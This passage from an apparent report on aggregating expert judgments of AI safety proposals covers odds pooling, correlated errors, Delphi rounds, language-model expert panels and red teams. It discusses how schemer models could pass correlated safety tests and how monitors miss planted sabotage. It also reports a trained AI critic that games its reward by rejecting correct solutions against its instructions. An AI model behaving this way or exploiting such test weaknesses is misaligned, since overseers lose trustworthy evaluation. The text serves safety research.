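final odds = starting odds × (first reviewer's odds / starting odds) × (second reviewer's odds / starting odds) × …

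The combined estimate can depend heavily on the probability reviewers started from. Suppose three reviewers with independent evidence each say 30%. If they started from 50%, each reviewer's evidence lowered their estimate, and the combined probability is about 7%. It is about 86% if they started from 10%, because the evidence then raised each estimate. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore measure extremizing from the starting probability rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from the base rate. There is no agreed base rate for the success of alignment plans, so a panel that wants to extremize would at least have to ask each reviewer what probability they would have given before reading the proposal.

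The other difficulty is that the reviewers' estimates may not be independent. If all three reviewers reached 70% by reading the same experiment, the combined estimate should still be 70%. When their information only partly overlaps, a common approach is to raise the pooled odds to a power d, using a smaller d when there is more overlap. With three reviewers at 70%, d = 1 leaves the estimate at 70%, d = 2 gives 84% and d = 3 gives 93%. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that with enough shared information, the best estimate can be closer to the starting probability than the average is.

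How much reviewers' evidence overlaps depends on what they use as well as what they read. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar describe two forecasters who follow the same campaign speech, one focusing on its content and the other on the audience. Similarly, two reviewers of the same proposal may contribute separate evidence if one checked the mathematics and the other the assumptions about human behaviour.

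*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, warns that d is another number that could be wrong. In a forecasting tournament, researchers can choose the value of d that would have worked best on earlier questions, but alignment reviewers have no comparable set of past proposals with known outcomes. A panel would usually do better to list the evidence behind each 70% estimate and check how much of it overlaps.

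### What pooling has gained in practice

Forecasting tournaments show that pooling works well on questions with clear answers. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used a formula based on log odds to combine predictions by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. The formula was more accurate than several widely used methods.

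The evidence closest to AI safety comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had been resolved. The group's median was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, which is about the gap between a typical forecaster and one who is better than five in six of the others. But the median did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, which had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

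In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, however, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that simple averages improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing random noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of the forecasters' information. A simple average of safety reviewers' estimates should therefore smooth out their individual inconsistencies but do little to correct an assumption they all get wrong.

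### Giving better forecasters more weight

Averaging everyone's estimates can also be worse than averaging those of a few good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which was not a statistically significant difference. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

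The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a formal method for weighting experts, usually called the classical model. Before the real questions, each expert answers some questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Experts give ranges, such as a low, middle and high value, instead of single numbers. They get one score for whether the true answers fall inside their ranges as often as they should, and another for how narrow the ranges are. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, which can be zero if the ranges are badly wrong.

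Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test uses other questions. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke ran that test on 33 professional studies, setting the weights with 80% of the questions with known answers and testing them on the remaining 20%, then repeating with different splits. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about once in a thousand times. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were somewhat less well calibrated than the equal-weight ones.

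AI safety reviewers could take a similar test. An organiser might ask them to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as whether a training method still works on a larger model, and give more weight to the estimates of those who did well. This would probably improve predictions about similar experiments, but it may not help with the larger questions. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. Weighting by accuracy would therefore probably have changed the group's estimates of those risks very little.

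### Splitting the difference with an equal

Philosophers have argued at length about what two people should do when they disagree and neither has the better record. They call such people epistemic peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

David Christensen's standard example, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each of them should become much less confident and treat the other's answer as about as likely to be right as their own. This does not mean settling on the average, $44, which is probably wrong.

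In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends giving a peer's view the same weight as your own. Suppose you instead considered yourself more likely to be right whenever you disagreed with a peer. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right more often, and were therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that equal weighting ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person judges it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misjudges it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, as if they had reasoned equally well. Kelly thinks the person who judged correctly should move less, but both will believe they judged correctly. A funder reading their reports is in a better position, because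 the funder can examine the arguments for 20% and 80% before considering who made them.

Elga also limits his own rule. Two people who disagree about abortion, for instance, usually disagree about many related moral questions too. If each sets aside everything in dispute, little remains to show that the other is equally reliable. Arguments about alignment are often like this. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about a cluster of connected questions, so neither they nor a funder can easily find neutral grounds for calling them peers.

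Sometimes two people should end up outside the range of their original opinions. Kenny Easwaran and colleagues, in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), discuss a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is right and then learns that a colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has just confirmed the judgment. Easwaran and colleagues propose combining probabilities p and q by the rule

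combined probability = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

This gives 99.9% for the doctors. It is the earlier odds calculation with a starting probability of 50%, and it has the same weaknesses. If both doctors took the dose from the same faulty table, the second opinion adds almost no evidence.

The rule also differs from the mean when reviewers disagree. If one says 10% and the other says 70%, the rule gives 21%, while the mean is 40%. The 10% counts for more because it is further from 50%. So the right compromise between two reviewers who deserve equal respect need not be halfway between their estimates.

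### Errors that reviewers share

Yaniv et al. (2012) divide an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias, which is a tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging more people's estimates reduces the random error. If everyone has the same bias, the average has it too.

Random errors can also overlap from one reviewer to the next. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then n reviewers are worth only

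n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten reviewers are worth 2.7, and even a thousand are worth no more than about 3.3. That is another reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the evidence that reviewers rely on. They imagine ten papers by an AI research agent, each supporting the claim that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten might share one unexamined assumption, such as that training works by selecting a character for the model to play. Every paper could then be correct within its stated uncertainty while the overall safety assessment is badly wrong.

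Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that the new model is a schemer. Each of ten papers reports a test that an honest model always passes, and the new model passes all ten. A schemer passes each test half the time by luck if the shared assumption is true, and passes every test if it is false. Each paper puts the chance that the assumption is false at 10%, so a schemer's chance of passing any one test is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 55%.

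An assessor who treats the papers as independent multiplies 55% by itself ten times and concludes that the chance of scheming is about 0.25%. The correct figure is about 9%, because there is one 10% chance that all ten tests are worthless, not ten separate chances. Adding more papers of the same kind would never bring the probability below 9%. An experiment that tested the assumption could lower it much further.

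Finding the shared assumption can be difficult. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlations to the agents, to biases that human reviewers have in common, and to shared methods and concepts. They add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. When two coins are tossed, for example, "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match" are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

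Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping the dependencies explicitly, which some safety-case methods already do with Bayesian networks. Another option is to have an agent pick a few key papers, so that there is less to combine. But then the assessment depends on trusting the agent's choice, which is hard to justify if the agents are what people are trying to assess.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

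In forecasts of AI progress, experts' errors have mostly not cancelled out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. It was mainly the leaders of AI companies who overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

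The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, across four AI benchmarks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, so any weighted average of the two estimates would have been at most 8.6%.

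The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best model in 2026 would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that earlier models, taken together, had already solved 20%, so the jump was smaller than it looked. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The table includes those forecasts and some of Todd's examples.

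| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
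| When AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, median about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some of these misses came from careful, respected forecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

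Todd's explanation of his own errors is a direct test of the midpoint reading. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep to the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between them. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so the midpoint was wrong. It was still a reasonable hedge, but if one of two theories is correct, the midpoint may match neither theory's prediction.

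Some forecasts have been accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in one survey for the end of 2025 were about right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

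A few forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

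Some pairs of forecasters did bracket the truth, such as Lifland and a typical superforecaster on benchmark scores. But an organiser could have benefited only by inviting enough forecasters who expected fast progress. If one forecaster in ten overestimates the pace of progress and the other nine underestimate it, the median is an underestimate. In 2022 or 2024, an organiser would have had no obvious reason to seek out people whom most experts considered extreme.

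Correcting every panel towards faster progress would also be a mistake. In the XPT, the same two groups again erred in the same direction on climate technology, but this time they expected too much progress. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The AI misses are also less independent than they look in the table, since many of them occurred because the same faster trend continued.

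None of these forecasts was about whether a safety technique would work, so they do not show whether reviewers are too pessimistic or too optimistic about alignment proposals. They matter most for O4, the objection about timing. A panel with the usual bias would overestimate how much time safety work has to finish before dangerous systems arrive. It would also expect useful research agents too late, which makes the plan look worse than it is. These errors have opposite effects on the panel's estimate, and either could be larger.

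### Attacked from both sides

Criticism from both sides is evidence for a proposal only if good proposals attract it more often than bad ones. People sometimes commit the fallacy of the middle by defending a proposal as probably about right because one camp calls it reckless and another calls it too cautious. But almost any proposal short of the most extreme has critics on both sides. If 90% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones have them, learning that a proposal has them should not change anyone's estimate.

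The average also depends on who takes part. If two reviewers give a plan a 10% and a 70% chance of working, the mean is 40%. If a third reviewer joins and says 1%, the mean drops to 27%, even if that reviewer has no new argument. A proposer could raise the mean by inviting an enthusiast.

Opposite criticisms can both be correct, too. Suppose a laboratory plans to have people check 45% of what its research agents produce. One reviewer objects that this is too little to catch sabotage, and another that it is more than the laboratory can afford. If catching sabotage requires checking at least 60% and the laboratory can afford only 30%, both reviewers are right. The plan is halfway between the two limits and meets neither. Changing the percentage would answer at most one objection. To answer both, the laboratory would have to make checking cheaper or find a way to catch sabotage while checking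 less.

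## Delphi rounds and structured discussion

The Delphi method gives reviewers a chance to correct one another, which averaging their judgments does not. Experts answer anonymously in repeated rounds, and after each round they learn what the others answered and can revise their own judgments. Researchers developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains that in committees one persuasive person could dominate, members wanted the group's approval, and few would retract an opinion they had stated in public.

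Dalkey and Helmer's experiment took place about ten years before they could publish it. Seven experts chose the best industrial targets for an attack and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third. At the start the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest, and by the end, Brown reports, it was about three times. (The final range in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, 167 to 360, is closer to a factor of two.)

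Nobody could check whether the final estimates were right. The experts also kept choosing quite different targets, and only the steel industry was on every list, so they agreed on a number but not on the plan behind it. Reviewers of a safety proposal could likewise all settle on 40% while expecting it to fail for unrelated reasons.

### The rounds, step by step

Brown illustrates the standard procedure with a question about the world's population in the year 2000.

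1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The organisers report the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. The experts revise their estimates if they wish and give reasons, such as better birth control for a low figure or medical advances for a high one.
3. The organisers send out the new median and range with a summary of the reasons. The experts say which arguments they find unconvincing, and why.
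4. The organisers summarise the counter-arguments and describe the majority and minority opinions. The experts give their final estimates, and the median becomes the group's answer.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) defines the Delphi method by three features: anonymous answers, feedback controlled by the organisers, and a statistic that represents the group's opinion.

In Brown's order, the experts see the median before they write down any reasons, so a reviewer who has found a fatal objection may not mention it after learning that everyone else is optimistic. Reviewers of proposals should therefore write out their objections in the first round.

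*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi in which the organisers invite experts whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. This helps bring out unusual objections, since the experts who raise them are likely to be outliers. But experts in the middle don't have to defend their answers, even if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

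The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, as Brown does, or continue until the panel agrees. Barrett and colleagues stopped when the standard deviation of their panel's estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Suppose 49 of 50 reviewers give a plan a 70% chance of working and the last gives it 5%, because she knows that its main test is worthless. The standard deviation is about 9 points, so this rule would treat the panel as having reached consensus and end the rounds, even if the other reviewers had not considered her objection.

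It is safer to stop when a further round produces no new arguments and few changed answers. If the reviewers are still split between 10% and 70% at that point, the organisers should report the split.

### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

RAND tested the method on questions with known answers. In a 1964 experiment that Brown describes, one group of staff answered almanac questions over four rounds with feedback, while a control group answered twice without it. The feedback group agreed more closely, but its estimates were no more accurate than the control group's second answers. The control group's answers also moved closer together, simply because people had thought about the questions again.

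Later results were more favorable to Delphi. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments with 14 groups made up mostly of students. Anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. Brown also describes an experiment in which Robert Campbell randomly divided the students in two business seminars. Those who used Delphi forecast 16 economic series more accurately than those who could talk freely.

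Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the studies that had compared Delphi with something else.

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having any sensible structure. They also warn that laboratory versions often differ from the original method, for instance in how expert the panel is and what feedback it gets. Their tally supports using Delphi instead of an open meeting, but it leaves out how large the improvements were, so it gives little idea of how much more accurate a panel of safety researchers would become.

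### Agreement from pressure

Harold Sackman, himself a RAND researcher, attacked the method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) after examining about 150 studies. He argued that the rounds produce agreement by pressing people to conform. Once respondents see the median, they effectively have the "correct" answer, because they know the organisers will publish it as the group's best estimate. Anyone who holds out also risks causing another tedious round. Sackman cites Dalkey's finding that showing respondents only the medians produced as much agreement as showing them medians with reasons. One would expect the reasons to have made more difference if people were mainly responding to arguments.

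He compares Delphi to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three. Within a few rounds, each group settled on a shared answer, although the light had never moved.

Another of his examples is a 1938 study of forecasts of the US Communist Party's membership. Of the people who received the correct past figures, 83% predicted between 30,000 and 40,000 members. Of those who received figures five times too high, 76% predicted between 150,000 and 200,000. This shows how easily a number can influence an estimate. The comparison with Delphi is partly unfair, though, because it was reasonable to trust what looked like membership records, while a panel median is only other people's opinion.

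Sackman also doubted that respondents thought very hard. He timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire from a Delphi study he had joined, and took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in such answers.

He concluded that organisations should stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. That went too far, given that Rowe and Wright later found that Delphi usually outperformed simple averaging. He conceded that he had not shown most Delphi results to be wrong, and he did not systematically compare the method with alternatives. But his point about agreement still holds, because people can converge for bad reasons even in a process that improves accuracy on average.

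The final numbers can hide an unanswered objection. Suppose five reviewers give a plan a 5%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70% chance of working. After seeing the median of 55%, the first reviewer moves to 45%, perhaps because she is tired of being the exception. The median doesn't change, but the range shrinks from 65 points to 25. The panel now looks much more certain, although nobody has answered her objection.

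### Letting reviewers talk

Written rounds clear up misunderstandings slowly, and the paired discussions in *TASTE* showed how often reviewers misread a proposal. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation to Delphi. Experts first investigate the question and answer privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, usually with a facilitator, before making second private estimates, which the organisers aggregate. The discussion is meant to help experts share evidence and notice where they read the question differently, and they don't have to reach a consensus.

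*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an application to AI. The researchers wanted to know how much AI systems of increasing ability would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability. Superforecasters ran an online workshop between the two rounds.

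Some answers suggest that the experts were overloaded. One expert, asked to adjust a starting value for AI's help, gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. Experts tended to report wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously, but the correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

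*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends keeping the same experts for every part of a model, because estimating one part helps with the next. This makes the estimates more consistent, but if the group makes a mistaken assumption, it can affect every estimate.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

The largest test of IDEA comes from repliCATS, a University of Melbourne project. Small groups read a claim from a published paper in the social or behavioural sciences and judged whether it would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same effect. The groups assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months as part of SCORE, a US defence research programme to develop quick ways of judging how far published findings can be trusted.

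In a 2023 validation study by Hannah Fraser and colleagues, the groups classified 84% of 25 claims correctly. The area under the curve was 0.94, meaning a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a 94% chance of getting a higher estimate than a randomly chosen claim that didn't.

A later SCORE study by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2025) found lower accuracy. Participants judged 100 claims from early papers about COVID-19, and researchers ran new replications of 29 of them. Experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier 84% came from only 25 claims, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 65% to 94%, and the gap between the studies may be partly chance. COVID-19 was also a new subject with little earlier work, and alignment proposals resemble it in that respect.

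Experience did not improve predictions much either, although beginners changed their estimates more after the discussion. A safety panel should therefore not assume that its senior members will predict best, particularly about untried methods.

### Several small groups instead of one crowd

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested discussion on a much larger scale at a public event in Buenos Aires, where 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers, representing twenty people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers.

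This seems to contradict Dalkey's finding that discussion made estimates worse. One difference is that Navajas and colleagues kept the groups apart and averaged their answers, so a persuasive person with a wrong answer could mislead at most four others. Using several groups is also safer than using one because each may settle on a different answer, as the mock NIH grant panels did. A laboratory with twenty reviewers could sensibly form four separate groups instead of holding one large meeting.

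Estimating the height of a tower suits group discussion because many people know something relevant, and a group can often recognise an absurd answer once somebody questions it. With a safety proposal, however, nineteen out of twenty reviewers may know nothing about the flaw that matters.

### Facts that only one person knows

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, every member knew the best candidate's faults but only a few of his good qualities, which differed from member to member. Together they still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because a group can identify the best choice only by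 combining what its members know separately.

Groups dwell on what everyone knows partly because more people can bring it up. If each of five reviewers has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Other reviewers can also confirm a shared fact, but they have to take a lone reviewer's word for a fact only that reviewer knows.

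Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the shared information than of the information held by one member, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Talking online instead of in person made no difference. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew.

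Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the shared facts favour the wrong answer, so these studies do not show how often real panels reach one. But a fatal objection can easily create the same situation. Suppose five reviewers have all read that an AI monitor caught 95% of planted sabotage, which favours the plan to use it. Only one of them knows that the planted examples were in the monitor's training data, which removes most of the evidence for the plan.

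When twenty reviewers are divided into four groups, an objection that only one reviewer raises can still have too little effect on the result. If all four groups start at 70% and her objection persuades her own group to lower its estimate to 10%, the average falls only to 55%, because the other three groups never heard it. The organiser should collect everyone's objections before any discussion and give every group the full list, including objections that only one person raised, which a summary of the "main themes" would probably leave out.

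### A Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study on 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, both in summary and in full. Saeri and colleagues filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, so anyone too busy to reconsider kept their original view. This removes some of the pressure Sackman described, since keeping an earlier answer took no effort.

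The experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. This definition still allows a minority to disagree. With 163 raters, the most for any risk, up to 16 could be two or more points away from the median.

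Agreement was much more common at the top of the scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. The scale may explain part of this difference, because experts who would have given anything from 5 to 8 on a longer scale all had to give 5.

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm and published the average, without setting a consensus threshold for severity. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that, if companies and governments do nothing new, dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The figure falls to 12% if companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts. The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. They also disagreed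 on priorities, and only 26.8% put the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three concerns.

These experts chose to answer a survey about AI risk and rated only risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. The researchers also didn't define the practical efforts, so two experts with the same estimate may have had different policies in mind.

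The written reasons matter because ratings alone can mislead, as they would have for one of the 24 risks. The experts gave low severity ratings to harm suffered by AI systems themselves, but the rating guide covered only harm to people and institutions. The comments showed that many experts had not known how to apply the guide. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

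Saeri and colleagues also say that evidence could resolve disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, while disagreements about who should be responsible depend on values. They add that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them. They did not ask which safety measures would work, so their study is a better guide to which problems need proposals than to whether a particular proposal is good.

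### Panels of language models

A Delphi study takes experts weeks or months, so several teams have tried replacing the experts with language models. Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate a panel of 50 members with 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each member gave a probability and then saw a summary of the panel's answers, for up to five rounds.

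The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which appeared online after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus forecasts and better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, especially as the human forecasters often had months of extra news. But calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", a panel that answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

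The panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to panel members whose answers changed little between rounds. That seems risky for reviewing objections, because a member who ignores a good argument gets more weight than one who changes their answer in response to it.

The panel then estimated how likely various defeaters in a cybersecurity safety case were to be correct. Ten separate runs gave similar results. For example, the panel put the probability that developers have reasons to avoid shutting down a dangerous system at 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the probability that models scheme and get around attempts to fine-tune them at 19%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

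This repeatability makes the process easier to audit, but it isn't evidence that 19% is right. All ten runs used the same model, so any systematic error it makes about scheming would affect all of them. The Metaculus test doesn't show that 19% is right either, because its questions had answers that could be checked later.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave panels of five simulated experts the results of most AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked them to predict the results of the agent left out. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results. The predictions became much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had been using knowledge about them. The ranges the panel members called plausible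 contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

They also compared the simulated panels with human ones. In one earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with an AI's help, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5 points.

On the ransomware questions, the difference between roles played by the same model fell from 2.4 points to 0.5 after feedback. The difference between models playing the same role fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by how closely a panel agrees at the end.

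A mistake in Lorenz and Fritz's own study shows the problem. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 each. The question was about the amount paid, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Averaging could not correct this, and another round might have persuaded the fifth to do the same. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the simulated experts' written reasons. When they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts'.

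Simulated panels may also be too optimistic about safety. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared nine human experts with five roles played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory should be cautious about relying on simulated experts alone to decide that a risk is small.

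These panels are more useful for preparing a human review. An organiser can use them to find an ambiguous question in an afternoon, before any expert has spent time on it, and can run them again whenever the evidence changes.

### What to keep when the material is objections

A final median is a poor summary of a review meant to find flaws. The organiser should keep every objection and the best reply to it, and ask whoever raised the objection whether the reply is good enough. The table shows an invented record from twelve reviewers of a plan to automate alignment research.

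| Objection | Raised by | Best reply | Authors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge conceptual research (O1) | 7 | Automate only empirical research at first | 2 withdrew it, 5 maintain it for later stages |
| The monitors share the agents' training and will miss the same errors (O2) | 1 | Use another company's model as the monitor | Maintains it for errors common to both models |
| The sabotage test was in the training data | 1 | The training records show that it was not | Withdrew it |

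The last two objections each came from one person, so a summary that listed only common concerns would have omitted both. One has an adequate answer, but the other is still open. The first row shows that a reply can satisfy some reviewers and not others, so the organiser has to ask each reviewer whether it answers the objection.

An objection counts as withdrawn only if the reviewer who raised it says so. Reviewers may not repeat an objection because they are tired or assume the organiser has recorded it. Others leave before the end, as 58 of the 272 experts did in Saeri and colleagues' study. If a reviewer raises her estimate from 5% to 45% without withdrawing her objection, the organiser should ask what changed her mind, because she may have seen a good reply or may only have moved towards the group's median.

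Reviewers can stay anonymous to one another throughout, provided the organiser knows who wrote what and can pass questions back to them. Reviewers should not have the final say on whether their own objections have been answered, because some people never give up a bad objection and others give up a good one too easily. If an objection could be fatal to the proposal, someone other than the proposer and the reviewer who raised it should check the reply, even if the reviewer has withdrawn the objection.

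## Red teams, devil's advocates and formal debate

An organiser can record every objection and still miss one that nobody wanted to raise. A junior researcher may hesitate to tell the head of her laboratory that the proposal's main test is worthless. If the organiser gives her the job of attacking the proposal, she risks less by saying so. The organiser will then hear more objections, but some will be weak, because a person whose job is to object will usually find something.

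Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) saw this happen with an AI critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. The critic received a higher reward when a weaker model, acting as judge, rejected a solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right. Later, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so and sometimes quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A laboratory that pays its red team for each flaw gives people a similar incentive.

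### Four ways to assign the attack

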